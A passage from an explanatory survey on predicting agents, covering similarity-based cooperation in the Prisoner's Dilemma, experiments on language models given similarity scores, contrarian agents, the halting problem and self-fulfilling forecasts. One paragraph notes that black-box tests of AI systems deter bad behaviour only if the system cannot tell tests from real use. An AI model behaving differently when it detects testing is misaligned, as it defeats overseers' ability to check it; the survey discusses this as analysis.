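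Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) defend the evidential side in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. They say separate agents may be alike because they have a common origin, like AI systems built on the same model or organisms that share genes, or because they independently arrived at the same solution to a problem. An agent that uses itself as evidence about similar agents will, on average, predict them more accurately. This is true whichever decision theory is right, because a causal decision theorist can also use her own inclinations to predict what a similar person will do, even though she denies that the prediction is a reason to act one way or the other.

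### How similar is similar enough

Few pairs of agents are exact copies. Suppose the partner's decision follows the player's own with probability b, which measures how similar the two are. To compare cooperating with defecting, the player also needs to know what the partner does the rest of the time.

If the partner would otherwise cooperate, then cooperating yields 3 for certain and defecting yields b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5. Cooperating is at least as good once b reaches (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2. If the partner would otherwise defect, cooperating yields 3b and defecting yields 1 for certain, so cooperating is better once b exceeds (P − S)/(R − S), or 1/3. If a partner that doesn't match always does the opposite, b is the probability of a match, and the threshold is 5/7.

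| A partner that doesn't match | Threshold when T, R, P, S are 5, 3, 1, 0 | Threshold when they are 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates anyway | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Defects anyway | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Does the opposite | 5/7 | 3/4 |

The player's choice can be scored as a forecast of the partner's. Its informedness is b if the partner acts independently the rest of the time, but only 2b − 1 if the partner does the opposite of the player the rest of the time. "60 per cent similar" could mean an informedness of 0.6 or of 0.2. In both games in the table, cooperation is the better choice at 0.6 and the worse one at 0.2.

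*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium concept based on similarity between players. Both players start with the same strategy, and a player who considers switching expects the other to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep its strategy. The strategy is a b-similarity equilibrium if no switch raises the player's expected payoff. At b = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. At b = 1, the players are exact copies and must follow the strategy that is best when both follow it, as in superrationality.

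With the usual payoffs, a player in mutual cooperation gains nothing by switching outright to defection if b is at least 1/2, and a player in mutual defection gains by switching to cooperation if b is above 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, players therefore have a reason to leave either outcome. The full definition also allows a player to switch to a mixed strategy, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. A cooperator who starts to defect occasionally gains 2 each time. With probability b, the partner also starts to defect occasionally, and the player loses 3 each time the partner does so. The two randomize independently, so they seldom defect at the same time. Cooperation is therefore stable only if 3b is at least 2, or b is at least 2/3. By a similar calculation, defectors gain by cooperating occasionally once b is above 1/4. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the equilibrium is to cooperate with probability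 (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is 2/3 when b = 1/2.

The limits of 1/2 for constant defection and 2/3 for occasional defection also apply to ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent with probability 1 − ε. That probability is its informedness, which corresponds to b here.

High similarity also limits how bad an equilibrium can be. Kundu and colleagues prove that in two-player games, each player's equilibrium payoff falls short of the payoff from the best shared strategy by at most (1 − b) times the gap between the game's highest and lowest payoffs. If the best shared strategy gives each player 3, the gap is 5 and b = 0.9, each player gets at least 2.5 in equilibrium, which rules out mutual defection. Every symmetric game with two players and two actions has a b-similarity equilibrium, but some games with three actions have none for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

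### Programs that see only how different they are

Similar agents can cooperate without evidential reasoning. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies a kind of program game in which the programs cannot read each other's code. Instead, each program receives a single number that measures how differently the two programs make the present decision, and chooses an action based on it. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the programs might learn that they came from the same code base. A neural network can use such a number much more easily than it could process another network of its own size.

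In the paper's main example, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each player submits only a threshold, which defines that player's program. Each program receives a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. It cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold.

Suppose both players choose a threshold of 1. There is no gap between their thresholds and the noise never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate. If Row lowers her threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. Her program now cooperates only when its noise is at most 0.8, and Column's only when its noise is at most 0.9. Row gains 1 each time she defects (20 per cent of the time) but loses 3 each time Column defects (10 per cent). Her average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, so she has no reason to lower the threshold.

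As with CliqueBot, even a causal decision theorist can recommend a threshold of 1. But the players still have to coordinate, because any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, and at 0.4 each program cooperates only 40 per cent of the time. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

The shape of the noise also matters. If the noise follows a bell curve and T and R are 3 and 2, the players must again choose the same threshold in equilibrium, but that threshold cannot be above the peak of the curve. When two identical programs play, each receives a number below the peak only half the time, so each can cooperate at most that often.

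The paper's main theorem is a folk theorem. For any pair of strategies that Tennenholtz's version allows, some way of calculating the number makes the pair an equilibrium, even if the number can only be 0 or 1. The proof sets the number to 0 if both programs are exactly the agreed ones and to 1 otherwise, and each program punishes its opponent when it sees a 1. CliqueBot compares the programs' texts itself, but here whoever calculates the number makes that comparison, and so needs to know both programs exactly.

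A second theorem shows that ordinary measures of difference allow fewer outcomes in symmetric games where each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two actions. If the measure meets some intuitive conditions, such as being lowest for exact copies, only one equilibrium payoff cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other, and it is the same for both players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players cooperate equally often in that equilibrium. Letting players read each other's full source code does not narrow the possibilities in this way.

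The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate from a number indicating how similar they were, in games with more complex actions. When two random networks took turns training to do as well as possible against each other, they generally ended up defecting. The researchers then added an earlier stage of training, in which networks learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against randomly generated networks. After this stage, pairs that trained against each other found partly cooperative equilibria.

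### Language models and similarity scores

Unlike these programs, a language model that reads a similarity score in its instructions can't change the score its partner reads, because the score is already fixed. Cooperating because of the score makes sense only if the model treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's choice.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that without such a score, recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length first. Kundu and colleagues told nine models that another agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to theirs, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They defined similarity as how alike the two agents were in reasoning about the same strategic problem, and told the models that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that both had the same information. The payoffs were 3,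 2, 1 and 0, and the researchers collected ten answers from each model at each level of similarity.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none to full, in a sharp step |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% at a score of 80%, then back to none |
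| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two actions throughout, with a slow rise |

The six models in the top three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. The researchers chose models partly to keep costs down, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models. They note that in Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory.

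The same premise can also lead to defection. At a similarity score of 100 per cent, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both argued that defection is the dominant choice, that the other agent reasons identically, and that both will therefore defect. This is the argument of the two causal twins. Very high similarity seems to have strengthened Claude Haiku 4.5's forecast that the other agent would defect, which may be why it stopped cooperating at scores above 80 per cent.

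The models' written reasoning suggests that the ones that cooperated did so out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to sort the arguments into 17 types. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every score, while concern for the total payoff was rare. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases.

Most models that calculated an expected payoff assumed that a partner who didn't match would defect, though a few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did. The effect of changing the payoffs also supports the first assumption. If a partner that doesn't match defects, raising R to 5 and T to 6 lowers the score above which cooperating has the higher expected payoff to 20 per cent, and R = 10 and T = 11 lowers it to 10 per cent. If such a partner does the opposite, the thresholds are 60 and 55 per cent.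 Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully from scores of 10 to 30 per cent upwards.

The same model can interpret the similarity score differently in another game. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Gemma always went straight when the score was 0 per cent. Its reasoning treated zero similarity as a perfect forecast that the other driver would do the opposite and swerve.

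Wording also affected some models. When the researchers replaced "similar" with "different" and reversed the percentages, Gemma cooperated only at 0 per cent different and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating. Gemini hardly changed. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated to some extent when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable.

A third player made cooperation much rarer. In this version, each player could keep one point or put it into a pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60 per cent or more. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time. Kundu and colleagues point out that if each partner follows with probability one half, both do so only a quarter of the time. But each contribution adds the same amount to everybody's payoff, so only the expected number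 of contributors matters. The threshold in their own theory is 50 per cent, as in the two-player game.

Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models to test whether a model's cooperation depends on meeting a copy of itself or only on meeting an agent that will decide as it does. Models cooperated about as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so cooperation depended on the expected match rather than on shared identity. Identical instructions to be rational also had opposite effects on different families of models, which casts some doubt on Hofstadter's premise that reasoning leads everyone to the same answer.

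### Believed similarity and measured accuracy

A similarity score is useful only if it reflects how well one agent's choice predicts the other's. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models account for this by telling them which set of questions a score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, personality tests, expert-level exam questions and the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. In two controls, the score compared random die rolls or coin tosses assigned to the agents and unrelated to their behaviour.

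The source of the similarity scores made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores based on random noise much as they did to the others. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the noise as irrelevant, and they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the random sequences matched completely.

The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for five of the models, based either on how often two models gave the same answers or on each model's own judgement of how similar another model's answers and explanations were to its own. Almost all the scores were between 62 and 99 per cent, except those for direct agreement on the expert-level exam, where the models often gave different answers. When the models were shown those low agreement scores before playing, they nearly always defected and averaged 1.02 points, just above the 1 point each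 player gets for mutual defection. When they were shown their own judgements of similarity on the same exam, they averaged 1.62. Showing them direct agreement on the moral and personality questions gave an average of about 1.72, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation.

These averages show that high scores produce cooperation, but not that the scores are accurate. One of the five models, GPT-5.4 mini, defects whatever its partner does, so the partner's choice has an informedness of zero as a forecast of GPT-5.4 mini's, however high the score. A model that trusts a score of 80 per cent and cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini will get nothing, while GPT-5.4 mini gets 3.

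Agreement rates can mislead for the same reason as hit rates. Two models that each answer "yes" to 90 per cent of questions, independently of each other, will agree 82 per cent of the time. To learn how well a model's own choice predicts its partner's, researchers would have to record the choices that pairs of models make in the game itself and compare how often the partner cooperates when the model cooperates and when it defects.

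Past behaviour can provide better evidence than a bare score. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents that plan ahead consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. They explain this by proposing that an agent infers from its partner's behaviour whether the two are similar, and then treats its own decision to cooperate as a sign that the partner will too. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents saw either the full history of their play with each other or records of how each had played against the same computer-controlled opponents. The records test similarity more cleanly, because agents with a shared history might also cooperate to reward each other's earlier moves.

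### Partial information about the other program

A predictor may have incomplete information about its target other than how similar the two are, such as which company built the target or how the target behaved in a few tests. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases with program games in which each program receives a signal that gives a probability for every program its opponent might be. They measure the signal by its transparency level, the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that it removes. The level ranges from 0 (no information) to 1 (exact identification).

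Their main theorem concerns undetectable deviations. A player has these if, whatever program they submit and whatever signal it receives, they could replace it with one that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action they choose. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's pure-strategy Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

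1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but Row's action is not her best reply to Column's.
2. Row can replace her program with one that looks the same to Column's program and takes the better action.
3. Column's program receives the same signal as before, so it does the same as before, and Row gains.
4. The original programs were therefore not in equilibrium after all.

A signal can reveal a great deal about a player's program and still let the player deviate undetected. For example, a library might contain eight equally likely programs in four pairs, where the two programs in a pair always take opposite actions on the same input. A signal that reveals the pair but not the member narrows the eight programs to two, which removes two of the three bits of uncertainty. But each player can still swap a program for its opposite without being noticed, so the players cannot sustain cooperation.

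Duclaux and colleagues apply the same reasoning to black-box testing of AI systems. If a tester sees only how a system behaves on certain inputs, the developer can change its behaviour on all other inputs without the tester noticing. As with simulated copies, the tests can deter bad behaviour only if the system cannot tell them from real use.

To measure how much information cooperation needs, Duclaux and colleagues adapted the eight programs from their main analysis, which include DupocBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Each adapted program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it knew who they were, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level. Suppose the signal indicates that the opponent is DupocBot with probability 0.5, CooperateBot with probability 0.2 and DefectBot with probability 0.3. The adapted DupocBot can prove that the first two would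 cooperate with it, so its total is 0.7. It cooperates at a caution level of 0.6 but defects at 0.8. Unlike the original, it can be exploited, because the opponent may be DefectBot.

The study varied the transparency level in steps of 0.01, using two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals treat programs as similar if they act alike against most opponents, and syntactic signals do so if their source code has a similar structure. At a caution level of 0.5, a fully cooperative equilibrium first appeared at a transparency level of 0.14 with behavioural signals and 0.07 with syntactic ones. At a caution level of 0.8, transparency had to reach 0.48 with behavioural signals; at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At a caution level of 1, programs cooperated only under full transparency.

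Outcomes in simulated populations of these programs changed just as abruptly at the threshold. At or above it, every population ended in full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where behavioural signals led them to cycle without settling.

With no information, all eight opponents are equally likely, and the adapted DupocBot can prove cooperation for three of them, a total probability of 0.375. A signal has only to raise this to 0.5, which helps explain why a threshold can be as low as 0.07. In a library with more defectors, the starting total would be lower and the signal would have to be stronger. The thresholds are therefore specific to these eight programs and to payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and are not general estimates of how much agents must know about each other. They also depend on the assumption that DupocBot's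 unresolved proofs about DBot and EBot do not fit within its budget. If the proofs do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but it no longer begins at a single threshold.

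## Agents that no predictor can get right

The predictors described so far fail mostly because they lack something, such as the target's source code, a faithful copy of the target or a reliable measure of similarity. Some targets can make a predictor wrong even when it has all of these.

### The contrarian agent

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box reads a forecast of which light it will turn on, then turns on the other one. Every forecast it reads is therefore wrong, even though its program needs only a few lines, involves no chance and can be made public.

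Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the problem as an equation. Let P be the forecast and A the target's action. The predictor needs P = A, but the target ensures that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution. The argument requires only that the target reads the forecast in time and reliably does the opposite.

More knowledge does not help the predictor. Suppose it must answer by noon and prints "red" whenever it can't find a correct answer. It and everyone else can then work out that the box will turn on the green light. But if it printed "green", the box would turn on the red light.

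The predictor's hit rate is zero, and if it forecasts each colour at least once, its informedness is −1. Reversing the forecasts usually improves a negative score, but here it works only for a bystander, who can privately reverse each forecast and be right every time. If the predictor reverses its own forecast, the box reads the reversed version, so the predictor is still wrong.

Stating probabilities does not help the predictor much. Suppose the box turns on the green light whenever the predictor gives green a probability of 50 per cent or less, and the red light otherwise. The predictor gets its best Brier score by saying 50 per cent every time, as a forecaster with no information would.

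A contrarian can't defy a forecast it hasn't seen. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that Alice could put her forecast of Bob's choice in a sealed envelope, or send him a cryptographic commitment to it. For example, she could combine the forecast with a long random number, scramble the two with a function that nobody can reverse in practice, and send Bob the result. After he acts, she reveals the forecast and the number, and Bob can scramble them himself to check that she hasn't changed her forecast. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* cites notes recording a similar view held by the logician Kurt Gödel, who thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible but that no mischievous person would ever learn it.

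The opaque box in Newcomb's problem hides the prediction, as the envelope does. If the box were transparent, a contrarian could take both boxes if the million was there and only the empty box if it wasn't. The predictor would then always be wrong, although the contrarian would give up $1,000 whenever the box was empty.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Hiding the forecast from the target does not help the predictor if the target can compute it. Alan Turing used this idea in 1936 to prove that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst points out the parallel with the contrarian box. The proof takes four steps.

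1. Suppose that a program H solves the halting problem.
2. Write a program D that reads the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it were reading its own code. If H answers "yes", D runs forever. If H answers "no", D stops.
3. Give D its own code. If H answers that D will stop, D runs forever. If H answers that D will run forever, D stops.
4. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such program exists.

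The contrarian program D runs the predictor to get the forecast of its own choice, then does the opposite. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) uses a similar program to represent an agent who falsifies predictions about herself, and concludes that no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every agent.

Rice's theorem extends this to other questions about behaviour, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes it as a generalisation of Turing's result. The theorem covers any property of what a program outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. No program can correctly determine, for every program it is given, whether that program has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 characters.

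No program can determine, for every program, whether it cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates. Suppose a program J could. Take any program X, and write a program Y that first runs X, ignores the result, and then cooperates. Y cooperates if and only if X eventually stops. Running J on Y would therefore show whether X stops, so J would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

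Both theorems show that every predictor gets some programs wrong or gives no answer for them. Neither limits a predictor's hit rate, because those programs may be rare among the ones it is given. A programmer could add the correct answer about D to H as a special case, but the corrected predictor would fail on a different contrarian. A table of correct answers exists for any finite list of programs, and the difficulty is finding those answers.

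Restricting the programs can remove the problem. If every loop in a program has a fixed number of repetitions, the program always stops, and a predictor can find out what it does by running it. A time limit works similarly if the predictor has more time than the target. A predictor limited to a million steps will fail against a contrarian that has two million, because the contrarian can run the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. But another predictor with ten million steps can run that contrarian to the end. AntiBot uses the same kind of self-reference to defeat a proof search of limited length.

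The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result about computing time, implies that there is no shortcut to predicting some agents, so predicting them may take as much computation as they use themselves. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* points out that this doesn't rule out prediction, because the predictor may have a faster computer than the agent.

### Prediction in a deterministic world

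Philosophers came to the contrarian through determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. If this intellect were part of the world and had to announce what the contrarian box would do, it seems that one of them would have to fail, even though neither could.

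In 1950 Karl Popper argued that no predictor could fully predict its own future. One of his arguments was that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question of the kind Gödel had shown to be undecidable. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, and its responses would be easy to predict.

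Donald MacKay argued in the 1960s that a forecast of a person's choice is true only if it would hold whether or not the person learned of it and believed it. By this standard, no forecast of a human action is true or false in advance. Rummens and Cuypers consider the standard implausible because people's actions often depend on what they have heard.

Michael Scriven (1965) described a contrarian who can defy a prediction without being told what it is. This "avoider" knows as much as the predictor, so he repeats the predictor's calculation and does the opposite of the result. Scriven concluded that in some situations human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even for a predictor with perfect knowledge.

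A year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes both the predictor and the avoider can finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, including the avoider's own calculation, and the avoider has to calculate what the predictor will forecast. In a simplified version, each needs at least one more step than the other uses, so they can't both finish. If the predictor has 1,000 steps and the avoider 900, the predictor finishes and the avoider runs out of time before learning what to contradict. If the avoider has 1,000 and the predictor 900, the predictor runs out of time and can only guess.

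Lewis and Richardson accept that every possible predictor has some avoider it can't predict. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that there is some avoider no predictor can predict. An avoider with unlimited time wouldn't necessarily qualify, because a predictor could have unlimited time too. Unless Scriven's premise is true after all, both would then calculate forever.

Rummens and Cuypers recover the stronger conclusion by setting a deadline for the forecast that leaves the target time to react. Speed then no longer matters, so one simple box defeats every predictor. They also consider a predictor that waits until it is too late for the target to respond, and argue that this is hardly prediction.

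An observer outside the world can work out what a predictor inside it will announce and how the box will respond, because the observer's forecast affects neither. The inside predictor's forecast is a physical event that helps determine the outcome. This influence is often too small to matter. For example, an astronomer who calculates Jupiter's orbit can ignore the gravitational effect of the calculation.

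Ismael argues that determinism does not guarantee a perfect predictor inside the world, because the predictor would need to know the total state of the world, and no part of the world can know it. However many events the predictor has recorded, an unrecorded one might still interfere. In relativity, for example, what happens here one second from now can depend on anything within 300,000 kilometres, but light leaving those places now has not yet arrived.

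This explains why nothing inside the world can predict everything, but predictors with a much easier task still fail on the box. Dorst makes a similar objection to explanations based on imprecise measurement. A device might turn on its green light whenever a lever is within a certain range, so small errors in measuring the lever's position make no difference. Ismael's other point applies to such devices too. To calculate what the box will do, the predictor has to include its own forecast, so it would first have to predict its own prediction.

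### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert proved a general theorem about predictors that are part of the world they predict in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). He represents a predictor by two functions of u, a complete possible history of the universe. X(u) is how the predictor is set up in that history, including the question it has to answer, and Y(u) is its answer, "yes" or "no". A third function, Γ(u), represents the fact to be predicted, such as tomorrow's weather.

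The device infers Γ if, for each value that Γ can take, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "Does Γ have this value?" in every possible history with that setup. Wolpert calls anything with this structure an inference device. Because the definition does not mention the order of events, it covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

For every inference device, there is some fact that it can't infer. The proof uses the question "Will your answer be 'no'?", which the device gets wrong whether it answers "yes" or "no".

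In a deterministic universe, Wolpert can turn this into a question about the future. He takes every state of the universe in which the device is displaying "yes" and uses the laws of physics to work out the states that follow a day later. The device is then asked whether tomorrow's state will lie outside this set. Either answer is wrong, because tomorrow's state will be in the set if the device displays "yes" and outside it if the device displays "no".

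The theorem assumes that the device is part of the universe, that it gives each answer in at least one possible history, and that it succeeds only if its answer is guaranteed to be correct. It does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics, the speed of light or limits on computing power. It holds even if somebody programs the correct answer into the device beforehand. But the fact that a given device cannot infer may be of no interest to anyone, and Wolpert also proves that for any single fact, some possible device can infer it.

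A second theorem, from Wolpert (2017), *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, shows that two devices trying to predict each other can't both succeed if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose Alice has to answer "Will Bob say yes?" while Bob has to answer "Will Alice say no?" Alice is right only if their answers are the same, and Bob is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

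Agents can still predict each other when their questions have compatible answers. If Alice and Bob each have to answer "Will the other say yes?", both can say yes and be right. Similarly, two FairBots can each prove that the other will cooperate.

Wolpert also considers devices that are only probably right. He measures accuracy as twice the hit rate minus one, averaged over the questions. When each device has two equally likely setups and the setups are independent, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. Both devices can reach 1/2 by always answering one question correctly and guessing at the other, which gives an average hit rate of 75 per cent. But if the setups are not independent and the troublesome combinations of setups are rare enough, both devices can be right almost every time. The second theorem therefore rules out guaranteed mutual prediction, but not a high hit rate.

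### Public forecasts that come true

Many agents react to forecasts without always doing the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers describe a fatalist, who always does what was forecast and so makes every forecast correct. Groups of people usually fall between the fatalist and the contrarian, who always does the opposite of what was forecast. Ismael notes that election forecasts influence who turns out to vote, and that stock traders respond to other people's predictions.

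In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose a candidate would get 62 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home if they expect an easy win, so each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50 costs her 0.2 points. If the forecast is f per cent, her share of the vote is

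V(f) = 62 − 0.2(f − 50) = 72 − 0.2f.

If a pollster publishes the original figure of 62 per cent, the candidate gets 59.6 per cent and the forecast is wrong. A published forecast of 60 per cent is correct, because she then gets 60 per cent. The correct forecast is a fixed point of V, a value f for which the resulting vote share, V(f), equals f.

A fixed point always exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the result. Because the result must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, it is at least as high as a forecast of 0 and no higher than a forecast of 100. The result and the forecast must therefore be equal at some forecast in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

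A fixed point may not exist if the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose the candidate gets 52 per cent of the vote if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and 48 per cent if it is higher. No published forecast can then be correct. The contrarian box's response also jumps, because it has only two possible actions. If the box turned on the green light with a probability of 1 minus the stated probability of green, a forecast of 50 per cent would give the correct odds, although the predictor would still be wrong about the colour half the time.

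Even when a correct public forecast exists, the forecaster has to know how people will react to it to find it. There may also be more than one correct forecast. A forecast that 5 per cent of a bank's customers will withdraw their money might come true because it reassures the others, while a forecast of 90 per cent might come true because it causes a panic. The forecaster then partly chooses the outcome, so a perfect record is weak evidence of skill.

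A public forecast of what every player in a game will do can remain correct only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. But Kuniavsky (2012), in *Mechanisms and Behavior Prediction*, constructs a pricing game that has none, so any forecast that both sellers know gives at least one of them a reason to depart from it.

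### Death in Damascus

Agents can also undermine forecasts of their own choices. In a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already used a reliable forecast of where the man will be to write either "Damascus" or "Aleppo" in an appointment book. The man can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and he will die if he is in the city Death wrote down.

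Suppose the forecast is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever city the man chooses. If he thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability x, the chance that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x). Causal decision theory holds this chance fixed when comparing the two cities.

| Man's estimate of the chance that he will go to Aleppo | Chance of survival in Aleppo | Chance of survival in Damascus |
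|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 70% | 34% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 90% | 10% |

Whether he expects to go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, the other city looks safer. His deliberation can settle only when he thinks he is 50 per cent likely to choose each city, since he then has no reason to prefer either. Under evidential decision theory, he never has a reason to prefer either city, because his chance of survival is 10 per cent whichever he chooses.

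*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a similar case in which Bob predicts his own actions well but is inclined to do the opposite of what he finally predicts. Like the man in Damascus, Bob defeats only the forecasts he knows about. Death's forecast stays in the book, and if it is as reliable as in the story, nine out of ten such travellers die, however often they change their minds. A traveller who tosses a coin that Death can't foresee will survive half the time.

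### Choosing at random

Suppose a target chooses among several options with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and a predictor names them with probabilities f₁, f₂ and so on. If the predictor has no information about the random draw, its hit rate is

f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + …

A predictor's chance of being right is a weighted average of the target's probabilities, so it can't exceed m, the largest of them. If the target chooses among three options with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, a predictor that always names the most likely option is right 70 per cent of the time. One that names each option as often as the target chooses it is right 54 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²).

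In matching pennies, m is lowest, at 50 per cent, for a player who shows heads and tails with equal probability. If a player shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the opponent can match 60 per cent of the time by always showing heads. If the loser pays the winner $1 each round, the opponent gains an average of 20 cents per round. People find it hard to make up random sequences, so the bound applies more reliably to players who use a coin or a machine.

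Even then, the bound holds only if the predictor knows nothing about the draw. A predictor that accurately measured a coin's flight could forecast how the coin would land. Lewis and Richardson note that randomising can make an avoider as unpredictable as the least predictable system available, such as a quantum device, but no more so.

Avoiding prediction is not always profitable. In Nozick's statement of Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the target will randomise. A target who tosses a coin to choose between one box and two then gets $500 on average, even though the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land.

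### Pseudorandom choices

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short seed into a long sequence of choices that look random. It is cryptographically secure if no program with a realistic amount of computing time can tell its output from true coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. No program with these limits can predict the next choice noticeably more than half the time either, because one that was right 51 per cent of the time could distinguish the sequence from coin tosses by checking whether its forecasts did better than chance. A player who uses a secure generator and keeps the seed secret is therefore almost as safe in matching pennies as one who tosses a fair coin, as long as the opponent's computing power is limited.

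A pseudorandom generator does not protect an agent from a predictor that knows both the generator and its seed. A predictor that knows only the generator could try every possible seed and keep those that fit the choices so far. With a 128-bit seed, about 150 observed heads-or-tails choices would almost certainly leave only one candidate. But trying all 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. A predictor with unlimited computing power could find the seed and then predict every later choice correctly.

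A carelessly chosen seed is much easier to find. If a program takes its seed from the time of day in milliseconds, there are only 86.4 million possibilities, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. About 40 observed choices would be enough to identify the right one. Some generators also have patterns that make guessing the seed unnecessary. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, passes many statistical tests, but anyone who sees 624 of its full 32-bit outputs in a row can calculate all the later ones.

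Nobody has proved that a secure generator exists. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, which would settle one of the main open problems in computer science. Confidence that a particular generator protects against prediction therefore rests on failed attempts to break it, whereas the 50 per cent bound for a truly random choice is a theorem.

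## Learning to predict an opponent from repeated play

Players who meet many times can predict each other's choices from past moves, even without the opponent's source code, a copy of the opponent or any measure of how similar they are. Their accuracy depends largely on what each player considered possible before the first round.

### Updating beliefs about a strategy

In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that gives a player's next action, or the probability of each action, after every history of play. A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using. After each round, she multiplies each of these by the probability of the opponent's latest move under that strategy, then rescales the results to add up to one.

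*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) illustrates this with matching pennies, in which Row wins if the coins match. In the example, Row starts out believing there is a 50 per cent chance that Column tosses a fair coin every round, a 25 per cent chance that Column always shows heads and a 25 per cent chance that Column always shows tails. Column then shows heads every time.

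| Heads seen so far | Fair coin | Always heads | Always tails | Row's forecast of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 94.1% | 0% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 99.9% |

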